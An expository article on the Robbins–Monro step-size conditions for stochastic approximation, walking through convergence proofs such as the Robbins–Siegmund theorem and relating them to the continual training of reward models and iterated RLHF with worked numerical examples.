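# Robbins–Monro step-size conditions and the continual training of reward models and deployed AI systems

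## What is stochastic approximation, and how is a reward model trained by it?

Stochastic approximation is the theory of finding a target through many small corrections, each based on a noisy observation. Robbins and Monro (1951) introduced the first such procedure in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* and proved that it converges. Its best-known descendant, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, is stochastic gradient descent, which developers now use to train neural networks.

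Those networks include reward models, which learn from human judgements to score the outputs of another model, such as a chatbot. Developers retrain reward models, and the chatbots that depend on them, as new feedback comes in, often with no planned end. The classical guarantee, however, assumes a fixed target and corrections that shrink according to the Robbins–Monro conditions, which require the step sizes to add up to infinity and their squares to add up to a finite number. How much of the guarantee applies to a system that never stops training depends on what counts as a correction and what counts as the target in that system.

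### Finding a root through noise

Robbins and Monro imagined an experimenter who can set a level x and observe a response whose average, M(x), is an unknown function of x. The task is to find the level at which the average response equals a chosen value α. Their own example comes from bioassay and sensitivity testing, where the experimenter learns only whether a subject responded. Suppose the aim is the dose to which 90% of subjects respond. After each trial the experimenter moves the dose by the rule

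xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ (α − yₙ),

where yₙ is 1 for a response and 0 for none. With α = 0.9, a response lowers the dose by 0.1aₙ and a lack of response raises it by 0.9aₙ. At the right dose nine small moves down cancel one large move up, on average. At a dose that is too high or too low, the average move leads back towards the right one. The experimenter never needs a formula for M.

According to Lai and Yuan's *Stochastic Approximation* (2021), Monro, Robbins's doctoral student, originally wanted to find the maximum of an unknown function. A smooth function has zero slope at its maxima and minima, so a root-finding method can find them from noisy observations of the slope, which is how the method came to be used to train models.

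In modern notation the update is

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + aₙ (h(θₙ) + εₙ).

- θₙ is the estimate before the n-th correction. It may be one number or the billions of parameters of a neural network.
- aₙ is the step size, a positive number that scales the n-th correction. Machine learning calls it the learning rate.
- h(θ) is the mean field, the average direction of the correction at parameter values θ. The target θ∗ is a point where h(θ∗) = 0.
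- εₙ is the noise, the gap between the n-th correction as observed and its average. The standard theory requires noise whose average is zero given everything that happened before, which mathematicians call martingale-difference noise.

Only the sum h(θₙ) + εₙ is observable. In the dose example, h(x) = α − M(x) and the noise εₙ is M(xₙ) − yₙ.

The ordinary running average is a special case. Let X₁, X₂, … be measurements of an unknown mean μ, and take aₙ = 1/n:

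θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + (1/n)(Xₙ − θₙ).

Here h(θ) = μ − θ and εₙ = Xₙ − μ. With measurements 4, 7 and 1, the estimate goes to 4 (the first step has size 1, so the measurement replaces the starting guess), then to 4 + ½·3 = 5.5, then to 5.5 − ⅓·4.5 = 4, which is the mean of the three. Every measurement ends up with the same weight. Lai and Yuan describe a more general case in which the average response is a straight line with known slope β. The step size 1/(nβ) then reproduces an averaging rule exactly, and the expected squared error after n observations is the noise variance divided by nβ².

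### What the early theorems proved

Robbins and Monro showed that the expected squared distance between xₙ and the root goes to zero, whatever the starting value. This is mean-square convergence, and it implies convergence in probability, which means that the chance of xₙ being further from the root than any fixed margin goes to zero. They assumed step sizes of the order of 1/n and responses that stay within a fixed bound. They also assumed that M lies below α on one side of the root and above it on the other, and that M either stays at least a fixed distance from α on both sides or is nondecreasing with positive slope at the root. They called these restrictions severe, and said they did not know whether a finite variance could replace the bound on the responses.

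Blum (1954), in *Approximation Methods which Converge with Probability one*, proved a stronger conclusion from weaker assumptions. In Lai and Yuan's summary, Blum let M grow at most linearly, and required only that the average correction point towards the root and stay bounded away from zero at intermediate distances from it. Blum proved almost-sure convergence, which means that, with probability one, a single run approaches the root and stays near it. *Multidimensional Stochastic Approximation Methods* (Blum, 1954) extended the result to k equations in k unknowns, which is necessary for applying it to models with many parameters. Dvoretzky (1956), in *On Stochastic Approximation*, then obtained both mean-square and almost-sure convergence from one theorem by treating the procedure as a convergent deterministic scheme with added noise.

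An error can converge to zero in mean square and in probability without converging almost surely. For example, suppose a system's error on day n is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, independently of all other days. The expected squared error on day n is 1/n, so the error converges to zero in mean square, and therefore in probability. But the probability of having no errors from day 101 to day N is 100/N, which is 10% for N = 1,000 and approaches zero as N grows. The limit is the same from any later starting day, so with probability 1 the system keeps having days with error 1, and almost-sure convergence fails.

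If the probability of a bad day instead falls as 1/n², the chance of seeing none from day 101 onwards is 100/101, about 99%. With probability one, each run has a last bad day, so the error converges almost surely. But if the error on a bad day n is n instead of 1, the expected squared error is n² × 1/n² = 1 on every day, and mean-square convergence fails even though the error still converges almost surely. So neither kind of convergence implies the other. A developer who maintains one system for years has only one run, so almost-sure convergence is the more relevant guarantee.

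### Learning scores from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score r of an answer to a prompt. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). People find it hard to give consistent absolute scores, so the training data are mostly comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer an annotator preferred.

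The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to labels. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that item A beats item B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. With strengths written as exponentials of scores, this becomes

p = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that only the difference between scores matters. Adding the same constant to all scores changes no prediction, so the target is not, strictly, the unique root that Robbins and Monro assumed. This ambiguity is harmless because adding a constant to every answer's score for a prompt does not change the ranking of those answers.

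Write d for r_A − r_B, and let the label y be 1 if the annotator preferred A and 0 otherwise. The logistic loss for the comparison is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Minimising its average brings the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the frequencies of the human labels. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) puts this in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), most of the terms cancel, and the gradient comes out as

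∇L = (p − y) ∇d,

the predicted probability minus the label, times the gradient of the score difference. Stochastic gradient descent moves against this gradient, so the update is

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + aₙ (yₙ − pₙ) ∇dₙ.

This has the same shape as the dose rule of 1951, with a yes-or-no observation set against a probability.

A toy reward model with two parameters illustrates one update. It scores an answer as θ₁ times its correctness plus θ₂ times its length in hundreds of words, starting with θ = (1.0, 0.5). Answer A has correctness 2 and length 1, so it scores 2.5. Answer B has correctness 1 and length 4, so it scores 3.0. The difference d is −0.5, and the predicted probability p that a person prefers A is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.378. The annotator prefers A, so y = 1 and y − p ≈ 0.622. The gradient of d is the difference between the two answers' features, (1, −3). With a step size of 0.1, the parameters change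 by 0.0622 × (1, −3), to about (1.062, 0.313). This gives correctness slightly more weight and length much less. The scores become 2.44 for A and 2.32 for B, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A rises to 0.53.

Suppose that 70% of annotators would prefer A. The average correction for this pair is then (0.7 − 0.378) ∇d, which is the pair's contribution to the mean field h. The rest of each correction is noise with mean zero, equal to +0.3 ∇d when the annotator prefers A and −0.7 ∇d otherwise. For this pair alone, the root is at p = 0.7, a score difference of about 0.85. Over a whole population of comparisons, h is the average of these contributions, and it can be zero either because every prediction matches the human frequencies or because the errors on different comparisons cancel. If annotators were unanimous on this pair alone, there would be no finite root, since a larger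 score difference would always fit better.

The factor y − p shrinks when the model already predicts the label with confidence, but it can't replace a shrinking step size where people disagree. At the root of the example, the corrections are still +0.3 and −0.7 times ∇d, and only the step size aₙ can make them smaller.

The learning rate only partly determines the length of an update, which also depends on ∇d, as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts*. For the weights of the last layer, the size of ∇d equals the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. Xie and colleagues grouped comparisons with nearly equal prediction errors and found that the gradients still grew with this distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, reasoning problems had the smallest average gradients, because the model represents a correct solution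 and a subtly wrong one similarly. Their remedy divides each correction by the ratio of the distance to its running average, and it improved results on the reasoning category by more than 5%. This reweighting also changes h, and it may move the root when the model cannot fit all the comparisons at once.

In practice, developers average the gradient over a batch of comparisons before each step, an option Robbins and Monro described for the dose problem. They tend to go through the data only once, usually to avoid overfitting. A single pass also fits the theory, because each comparison is a fresh draw from the population and the noise averages to zero around the population's mean field. With several passes, the draws repeat, and the procedure moves toward the root for that particular dataset.

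### The loop and its three clocks

The reward model exists to train a policy, the model that produces the outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons between its outputs, and then adjust the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from a reference model.

The second term, weighted by β, keeps the policy close to where it started. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation. As Chen and colleagues describe it, an answer's score is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference model's. The logistic loss is the same, so each comparison adjusts the policy's parameters in proportion to the label minus the predicted probability.

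After one pass through these stages, the improved policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the model's scores for them become less reliable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed to address this with iterated RLHF, in which developers collect comparisons on the best current policy, mix them with the old ones, retrain the reward models and then the policies, and "reiterate this process indefinitely". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes production systems as an ongoing process, rarely a single pass.

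In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) wrote the loop out as an algorithm and ran it for four rounds on small models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of the annotators. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the data for five passes, starting from the same base each round, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

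The n in aₙ counts corrections, and in a loop like this three different things could count as a correction. The most frequent is the gradient step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model behind InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, was trained for one pass over the data in batches of 64, with a learning rate that started at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value. With about 33,000 prompts, that is roughly 500 steps. The population of comparisons is fixed within such a run, and the update is recognisably the one Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951.

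The step size is harder to identify on the slower timescale of training rounds. In Wolf and colleagues' loop, the reward model restarts each round, so the data link one round to the next. If the developer pools equal batches from all rounds, the newest batch makes up 1/k of the data in round k, just as the newest measurement does in a running average. If the developer keeps only the newest batch, its weight is 1 in every round. This share of the data corresponds exactly to a step size for an average, but only roughly for a neural network. The mean field can also change between rounds, because the comparisons do. *Llama 2* (2023) describes collecting preferences in batches, with annotators starting on simple prompts and moving to more complex ones.

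Deployment has its own clock, which advances when users receive a new version. A company may complete several rounds in-house before one release, or it may update a live system so often that rounds and releases nearly coincide. After a release, users give feedback on the new version's answers, regardless of the learning rate at the time. A decaying learning rate, as developers usually report it, decays over gradient steps, not over rounds or releases. If each retraining run repeats the same schedule, the rate falls during a run and jumps back up at the start of the next.

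## Why must the step sizes shrink, and how fast?

Each correction moves the estimate towards the target on average, but it also adds noise. Which of the two effects is larger depends on how far away the target is. Consider again the estimate of an unknown mean μ from noisy measurements, where h(θ) = μ − θ. If the estimate is a distance D from the mean, the measurements have variance s² and the step size is a, the expected squared distance after the correction is

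(1 − a)²D² + a²s².

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is new noise. Suppose s = 3 and a = 0.1. From a distance of 2, a step lowers the squared distance on average from 4 to 3.33. From a distance of 0.2, the same step size raises it on average from 0.04 to about 0.12. A correction helps on average only if a is below 2D²/(D² + s²), which is about 0.62 at the larger distance and 0.009 at the smaller one. The steps must therefore keep shrinking for the estimate to keep improving. With a constant step size, improvement stops at a noise floor.

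If the steps shrink too fast, the estimate can stop before it reaches the target. Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026) write in *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* that steps must be "large enough to make progress, but small enough to control fresh noise". To study this conflict, they built a two-parameter problem in which one parameter has to cross nearly flat regions, the other receives the noise, and a single step size has to suit both.

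The Robbins–Monro conditions resolve this conflict because steps in a consistent direction add up faster than random ones. A hundred steps of 0.1 in the same direction cover a distance of 10, but if each goes forwards or backwards at random, they typically end about 1 from where they began, because most of them cancel. So the sum of the step sizes limits how far the mean field can carry the estimate, while the variance of the accumulated noise is s² times the sum of the squared step sizes. With aₙ = 1/n, the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares sum to about 1.64. *An introduction to stochastic approximation* (Combes, 2013) uses the same step sizes to show why the noise eventually stops mattering. The variance of all the noise from the n-th correction onwards is at most s² times the remaining sum of squares. This bound is about s²/100 at the hundredth correction and goes to zero as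 n grows.

This reasoning is only a heuristic, because each random push also changes the point at which the mean field is evaluated next. A proof has to account for the noise and the mean field together.

### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Herbert Robbins returned to the problem twenty years after his paper with Monro. In 1971 he and David Siegmund published a theorem about random quantities that tend to fall but sometimes get pushed up. Let Vₙ be a nonnegative measure of error before the n-th correction. Suppose that there are nonnegative quantities Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ, all determined by the past, such that for every n

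E[Vₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 + Aₙ)Vₙ + Bₙ − Cₙ.

Suppose also that, with probability one, the Aₙ have a finite sum and so do the Bₙ. Then, with probability one,

- Vₙ converges to a finite limit, and
- the Cₙ have a finite sum.

Neri, Pischke and Powell (2025) explain in *An Abstract Effective Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Processes* that, in most applications, Vₙ represents the distance to a target, and Aₙ and Bₙ come from the noise. Cₙ is the expected progress. The limit of Vₙ need not be zero and can differ between runs, so the theorem alone does not show that an algorithm reaches its target. The survey *Convergence of sequences* (2021) calls the theorem the most used result of its kind in the stochastic literature, and notes that Gladyshev had earlier used a special case to prove that the Robbins–Monro procedure converges.

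The proof uses supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than its current value. One example is the fortune of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale converges with probability one if it never falls below some fixed level. If a share price of this kind swung forever between 10 and 20, an investor could make unlimited gains by repeatedly buying at 10 and selling at 20, while the fixed lower level would limit any loss. Such gains are impossible when the price never rises on average, so the swings must stop.

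Vₙ is only an "almost supermartingale", as Robbins and Siegmund called it, because Aₙ and Bₙ allow its expected value to rise. The standard proof, which *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) sets out, adjusts Vₙ so that Doob's theorem applies.

1. **Remove the growth factors.** Divide Vₙ by the product of all the earlier factors (1 + Aᵢ), and rescale Bₙ and Cₙ to match. Because the Aᵢ have a finite sum, the product has a finite limit, and dividing by it cannot hide a failure to converge. The inequality becomes E[Vₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ Vₙ + Bₙ − Cₙ.
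2. **Keep accounts.** Let Mₙ be Vₙ plus all the earlier Cᵢ minus all the earlier Bᵢ. The expected value of Mₙ₊₁ is then at most Mₙ, so Mₙ is a supermartingale.
3. **Find a lower limit.** Vₙ and the Cᵢ are nonnegative, so Mₙ can never fall below minus the sum of the Bᵢ. If that sum has a fixed upper limit, Doob's theorem applies and Mₙ converges. If the sum is finite but varies from run to run, the proof freezes the process just before the sum would exceed a chosen cap, applies Doob's theorem to the frozen process, and then raises the cap. Every run with a finite sum stays below some cap, so the result covers it.
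4. **Separate the terms.** Since Mₙ and the sum of the Bᵢ both converge, Vₙ plus the sum of the earlier Cᵢ converges too. The sum of the Cᵢ can only grow, and it cannot grow without limit because Vₙ is never negative. So it converges, and Vₙ must converge as well.

### From the theorem to the target

To apply the theorem, let F be the average loss, so the mean field is h(θ) = −∇F(θ), and let Vₙ = ‖θₙ − θ∗‖² be the squared distance from the target. Three assumptions simplify the calculation.

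- F is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least some m > 0. It then has exactly one minimum, θ∗, and (θ − θ∗)·h(θ) ≤ −m‖θ − θ∗‖². In other words, the mean field always has a component towards the target, and that component grows with distance.
- The gradient changes at most K times as fast as the parameters, so ‖h(θ)‖ ≤ K‖θ − θ∗‖.
- The noise has mean zero given the past, and its variance is at most s².

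Subtracting θ∗ from both sides of the update and squaring gives

Vₙ₊₁ = Vₙ + 2aₙ(θₙ − θ∗)·h(θₙ) + 2aₙ(θₙ − θ∗)·εₙ + aₙ²‖h(θₙ) + εₙ‖².

Now take the average given the past, one term at a time. Strong convexity makes the second term at most −2maₙVₙ. The third term vanishes, because θₙ − θ∗ is already fixed and εₙ averages to zero. In the last term, the product of h(θₙ) and εₙ also averages to zero, which leaves at most aₙ²(K²Vₙ + s²). Altogether,

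E[Vₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 + K²aₙ²)Vₙ + s²aₙ² − 2maₙVₙ.

This is the inequality of Robbins and Siegmund, with Aₙ = K²aₙ², Bₙ = s²aₙ² and Cₙ = 2maₙVₙ.

If the aₙ² have a finite sum, then so do the Aₙ and the Bₙ, and the theorem applies. The squared distance then converges to some limit V∞, and the sum of the aₙVₙ is finite.

The other condition, that the aₙ have an infinite sum, shows that V∞ is zero. If V∞ were positive, Vₙ would eventually stay above V∞/2, and from then on the sum of the aₙVₙ would be at least V∞/2 times the sum of the aₙ. The sum of the aₙ is infinite even without its early terms, so the sum of the aₙVₙ would be infinite too, which contradicts the theorem. The estimate therefore converges to θ∗ with probability one.

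Weissmann reaches the same conclusion by tracking how far the loss is above its minimum, rather than the squared distance. He also shows that, if no step size exceeds 1/K, the expected squared distance after a correction is at most (1 − maₙ) times the previous one, plus s²aₙ². This bound has no growth factor, and its progress term is proportional to the step size while its noise term is proportional to the step size squared.

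The Robbins-Siegmund theorem gives no convergence rate. Neri and Powell (2024) point out in *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem* that no general rate is possible, because Doob's supermartingale convergence theorem is a special case of it and supermartingales can converge arbitrarily slowly.

### Steps that shrink too fast

The easiest way to see what the infinite sum does is to remove the noise and use step sizes with a finite sum. Take the mean field h(θ) = θ∗ − θ, which has slope one, and let aₙ = 1/n² from n = 2. Each correction multiplies the error by

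1 − 1/n² = (n − 1)(n + 1)/n².

After the first correction, 3/4 of the initial error remains. After the second, 2/3 remains, and after the third, 5/8. Most of the factors cancel in the product, and after the correction with n = N the remaining share is exactly (N + 1)/(2N). This is 50.5% at N = 100 and never falls below 50%. If the estimate starts 10 units from the target, it ends 5 units away, even though every observation is perfect and every correction points in the right direction. (The example starts at n = 2 because a step size of 1 would land exactly on the target when there is no noise.)

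With aₙ = 1/n, again starting from n = 2, each correction multiplies the error by (n − 1)/n. After the correction with n = N, 1/N of the initial error remains, which goes to zero as N grows.

The estimate does converge in the first case. Its changes shrink, and a plot of the parameters against time would flatten out, just as it would near the target. The Robbins–Siegmund theorem applies because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, but it guarantees only that the squared distance to the target has a limit. That limit is a quarter of the initial squared distance, so it depends on where the run began. A training curve that has flattened under a decaying learning rate is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached its target.

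For step sizes aₙ = n^(−ρ), the outcome depends on ρ. The table gives both sums, starting from n = 1, for four values of ρ.

| Step size | Sum of the first million steps | Sum of all steps | Sum of the first million squares | Sum of all squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² (ρ = 2) | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 1/n (ρ = 1) | 14.4 | infinite | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 1/n^0.75 (ρ = 0.75) | 123 | infinite | 2.61 | 2.61 |
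| 1/√n (ρ = 0.5) | 1,999 | infinite | 14.4 | infinite |

Above ρ = 1, both sums are finite, and the estimate can stop short of the target. For ρ above 1/2 and up to 1, the step sizes meet both Robbins–Monro conditions. At ρ = 1, the sum of the steps is still infinite, but it grows so slowly that doubling the 14.4 in the table would take about 1.8 trillion corrections. At or below ρ = 1/2, the sum of the squared steps is infinite and this proof no longer works, although the estimate may still converge. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for some of these more slowly shrinking step sizes, under further assumptions about the loss and the noise.

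The range of exponents can also narrow when the samples are not independent. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses the Robbins–Siegmund theorem in machine-checked convergence proofs for two classic reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning. Both learn to predict future rewards from a sequence of experiences in which each situation depends on the one before. For linear temporal-difference learning, the formal theorem covers exponents strictly between 2/3 and 1.

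### What else the proof assumes

The step sizes are only part of the argument. The proof also uses five assumptions about the system.

- **The target stays fixed.** Vₙ and Vₙ₊₁ measure the distance to the same θ∗. If the target moves between corrections, the inequality gains terms that depend on the movement, and small step sizes do nothing to make those terms summable.
- **The noise has mean zero given the past.** This removes the term 2aₙ(θₙ − θ∗)·εₙ.
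- **The mean field points towards the target.** This makes Cₙ nonnegative, and positive whenever the estimate is away from θ∗.
- **The corrections do not grow too fast.** Both the mean field and the typical size of the noise may grow with distance from the target, but at most in proportion to it. The growth then goes into Aₙ, which is multiplied by aₙ² and so remains summable.
- **The step size does not depend on the current observation.** The developer may fix it in advance or choose it from past results.

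The proof does not need to assume that the parameters stay bounded, because a squared distance that converges also stays bounded. The main alternative proof, which Combes presents, compares the path of the estimates with the solution of the differential equation dθ/dt = h(θ). It can handle more complicated mean fields, but it requires boundedness as a separate assumption, which Combes says is sometimes difficult to prove.

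The zero-mean assumption keeps the noise's contribution to the inequality proportional to aₙ². If every correction also contained a constant bias b, the inequality would gain an extra term, 2aₙ(θₙ − θ∗)·b, which is proportional to aₙ. The sum of the aₙ is infinite so that the estimate can reach a distant target, but this also lets a persistent bias accumulate.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the conclusion fails when the disturbance Bₙ is proportional to aₙ instead of aₙ². The step size is n^(−3/4), which meets both Robbins–Monro conditions. At each step the error is multiplied by 1 − aₙ and then, with probability 1/n, jumps up by n^(1/4), so the average jump is exactly aₙ. The jumps become rarer but larger, and with probability one there are infinitely many of them, so the error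 is unbounded. Liu and colleagues prove that if each change in Vₙ is at most a constant times aₙ(Vₙ + 1), then Vₙ does settle into a bounded interval, though it need not converge to zero.

Weissmann shows that the zero-mean property holds when each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. For a reward model, that means one unchanging population of prompts, answers and annotators.

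The assumption about step sizes excludes some common training methods. Ou and colleagues note that gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a maximum length, generally falls outside their class of step-size rules because it makes the effective step size depend on the current gradient. For example, suppose the correction at the target is +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, as it would be, up to scale, in the dose problem of 1951. The average correction is zero, but if the developer clips corrections at a length of 2, the +9 becomes +2 and the average becomes −0.7. Clipping has moved the root, so shrinking the step size makes the procedure converge to the wrong place.

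The requirement that the mean field point towards the target is weaker than strong convexity. It only requires (θ − θ∗)·h(θ) to be negative everywhere except at the target, and to stay below some fixed negative number on any ring around the target with a positive inner radius and a finite outer radius. Neri and Powell describe how the convergence proof works under a condition of this kind. If V∞ were positive, the estimate would eventually stay within such a ring, every correction would bring progress of at least a fixed multiple of aₙ, and the total progress would be infinite, which the theorem rules out.

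The weaker condition covers a simple reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the toy model with correctness and length. For one comparison with feature difference x, the correction is (y − p)x, which is no longer than x because y − p lies between −1 and 1. If the features have a fixed maximum size, the corrections therefore stay bounded however large the weights become. The logistic loss is convex in the weights but not strongly convex, because its curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model becomes confident. Even so, the mean field points towards the best weights from everywhere, provided the best weights are finite and unique. They are not finite if some choice of weights ranks every pair as all the annotators do, and they are not unique if some combination of features never differs between the two answers.

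With those exceptions, a linear reward model that learns from an endless stream of fresh comparisons converges almost surely to the best linear fit if its step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. The result applies when a developer freezes a language model and trains only the final layer that outputs the score, but not when the developer trains the whole network, because the loss is then no longer convex.

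### Losses with more than one minimum

For a non-convex loss there may be no single θ∗ from which to measure distance. The proof can follow the loss itself instead. Let F∗ be the greatest lower bound of F and let Vₙ = F(θₙ) − F∗. If the gradient changes at most K times as fast as the parameters, and the noise has mean zero and variance at most s², then

E[Vₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ Vₙ + ½Ks²aₙ² − aₙ(1 − ½Kaₙ)‖∇F(θₙ)‖².

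Once aₙ has fallen below 1/K, the factor in brackets is at least one half, so the theorem applies. The loss therefore converges, and the sum of the aₙ‖∇F(θₙ)‖² is finite. Because the aₙ sum to infinity, the gradient cannot stay above any positive level forever. Weissmann's version of the result shows that the gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, but does not rule out that it keeps rising in between.

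Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, ruled that possibility out by proving that, with probability one, either the loss falls to minus infinity or it converges and its gradient tends to zero. The argument is simplest when the errors are small and not random. Suppose that the gradient rose from below ε/2 to above ε infinitely often. Because the gradient changes at a limited rate, each rise would move the parameters at least a fixed distance, which would use up at least a fixed total of step size. The gradient would be at least about ε/2 throughout the rise, so the loss would fall by at least a fixed amount, apart from error terms that become negligible. Infinitely many such falls are impossible if the loss converges to a finite value. The proof for random noise is longer, partly because it does not assume that the loss has a lower bound.

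A gradient of zero does not identify the best parameters. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show only that every limit point of the estimates is a stationary point, a category that includes local minima and saddle points. Consider the loss

F(θ) = cos θ + 0.1(θ − 1)²,

whose gradient changes at most 1.2 times as fast as θ. It has a minimum near θ = 2.78, where the loss is about −0.62, and another near θ = −2.40, where it is about 0.42. Without noise, and with Robbins–Monro step sizes that start small, a run from θ = −3 converges to the worse minimum. Noise may carry some runs over the hump between the two, but the shrinking steps make a crossing less and less likely.

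The parameters may not converge even if the gradient tends to zero. For a single pair on which annotators are unanimous, the gradient has no finite root, so an infinite sum of step sizes lets the score difference grow without limit. Jin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the loss becomes infinite as the parameters do. Developers can meet this assumption by adding a penalty on large weights, which also moves the minimum slightly.

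The smoothness assumption is also hard to verify for a deep network. Each layer's weights multiply the previous layer's outputs, so the gradient can change faster as the weights grow, and a fixed K may exist only while the weights stay within some region. If the assumptions do hold for a reward model trained in full, the theorem shows that its average gradient tends to zero, so small changes in the parameters would eventually improve the fit at a negligible rate at most. A much better fit to the human labels may still exist elsewhere in the parameter space.

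## Are both conditions necessary, and what do they promise for a finite run?

For a fixed target, the first Robbins–Monro condition is necessary but the second is not. If the step sizes have a finite sum, the estimate can fall short of the target even without noise, as in the example with step size 1/n². A guarantee that covers every starting point therefore needs an infinite sum.

The case for the second condition is weaker. The mean field gradually erases old random pushes as it pulls the estimate back towards the target, but the simplest argument for the condition adds up the variance of every push as if the estimate kept them all. If the step sizes shrink more slowly than 1/n, an estimate of a mean retains only the noise from roughly the last 1/aₙ corrections. Its variance is about aₙs²/2, which goes to zero whenever the step sizes do. *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic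 Approximation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that mean-square convergence therefore needs only an infinite sum and step sizes that tend to zero. Almost-sure convergence is harder because each run must eventually stop having large errors.

### What the second condition guards against

Suppose the noise at the n-th correction is +√n or −√n with probability 1/(2n) each, and zero otherwise. Its variance is always 1. If the step size is 1/√n, every shock moves the estimate by exactly 1. The shocks are independent and occur with probability 1/n, like the daily errors in the earlier example, so with probability one they never stop. The expected squared error goes to zero, but the shocks keep knocking each run away from the target. This is a simplified form of a counterexample by Nguyen and colleagues.

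The same reasoning explains why the second condition squares the step sizes. To move the estimate by at least c at step n, the noise must have size at least c/aₙ. If its variance is at most s², Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of such a shock to s²aₙ²/c². The expected number of these shocks over a whole run is at most s²/c² times the sum of the squared step sizes. If that sum is finite, a run has only finitely many shocks that move the estimate by at least c, for any c > 0.

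Noise with lighter tails allows larger steps. If the average of |εₙ|ᵖ stays below a fixed bound, the probability of a shock that moves the estimate by c is at most a constant times aₙᵖ, so the condition becomes a finite sum of aₙᵖ instead of aₙ². Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for any p above 1, this is enough for almost-sure convergence when the mean field pulls towards the target in proportion to the distance. For step sizes n^(−ρ), the theorem covers exponents above 1/p and up to 1, and there is a counterexample for every positive exponent at or below 1/p. With four moments (p = 4), the exponent can be anything above 1/4. With p = 1.5, which allows infinite variance, it must exceed 2/3, so some step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions are too large. The finite sum of squares is therefore the right condition for a developer who knows only that the variance is finite.

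The counterexamples use noise whose distribution changes over time. When the noise always has the same distribution, the boundary case ρ = 1/p is more complicated, and the ordinary running average, with ρ = 1, converges even if only the mean is finite.

For a linear reward model with bounded features, the noise is bounded, so all its moments are finite. A second theorem by Nguyen and colleagues covers smooth convex losses, such as the logistic loss, if the set of best parameters is bounded and the noise does not grow with distance. Such a reward model therefore converges almost surely for every exponent above 0 and up to 1 if the best weights are finite and unique.

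The restriction on the noise matters. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional problem in which the pull towards the target has limited strength, while the noise acts at right angles to that pull and grows in proportion to the estimate's distance from the target. By Pythagoras's theorem, every sideways push moves the estimate further from the target. If the squared step sizes have an infinite sum, these increases in distance can add up without limit.

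### Earlier results on slower steps

Lauand and Meyn (2024), in *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation*, proved almost-sure convergence for step sizes n^(−ρ) with any ρ strictly between 0 and 1. They assume that the noise comes from a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends on the past only through the previous state. The parameters may influence the effect of the noise but not the chain itself.

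Their main step is to show that, for every p, the expected p-th power of the error is at most a constant times aₙ^(p/2). With ρ = 1/4 and p = 10, this bound is proportional to n^(−1.25), which has a finite sum. By Markov's inequality, the probabilities that the error exceeds a given margin then also have a finite sum, so each run exceeds that margin only finitely often.

There were proofs of almost-sure convergence for ρ at or below 1/2 before Lauand and Meyn's, although they write that they know of none, even for martingale-difference noise. Benaïm's *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (1999) allows the step sizes to decay more slowly when higher moments of the noise are bounded. If the q-th moment is bounded for some q of at least 2, the condition is that the sum of aₙ^(1+q/2) is finite. For q = 4 this allows any ρ above 1/3, and if all moments are bounded it allows any positive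 ρ. Kushner and Yin's textbook on stochastic approximation contains similar conditions. These results either assume that the estimates stay bounded or force them to.

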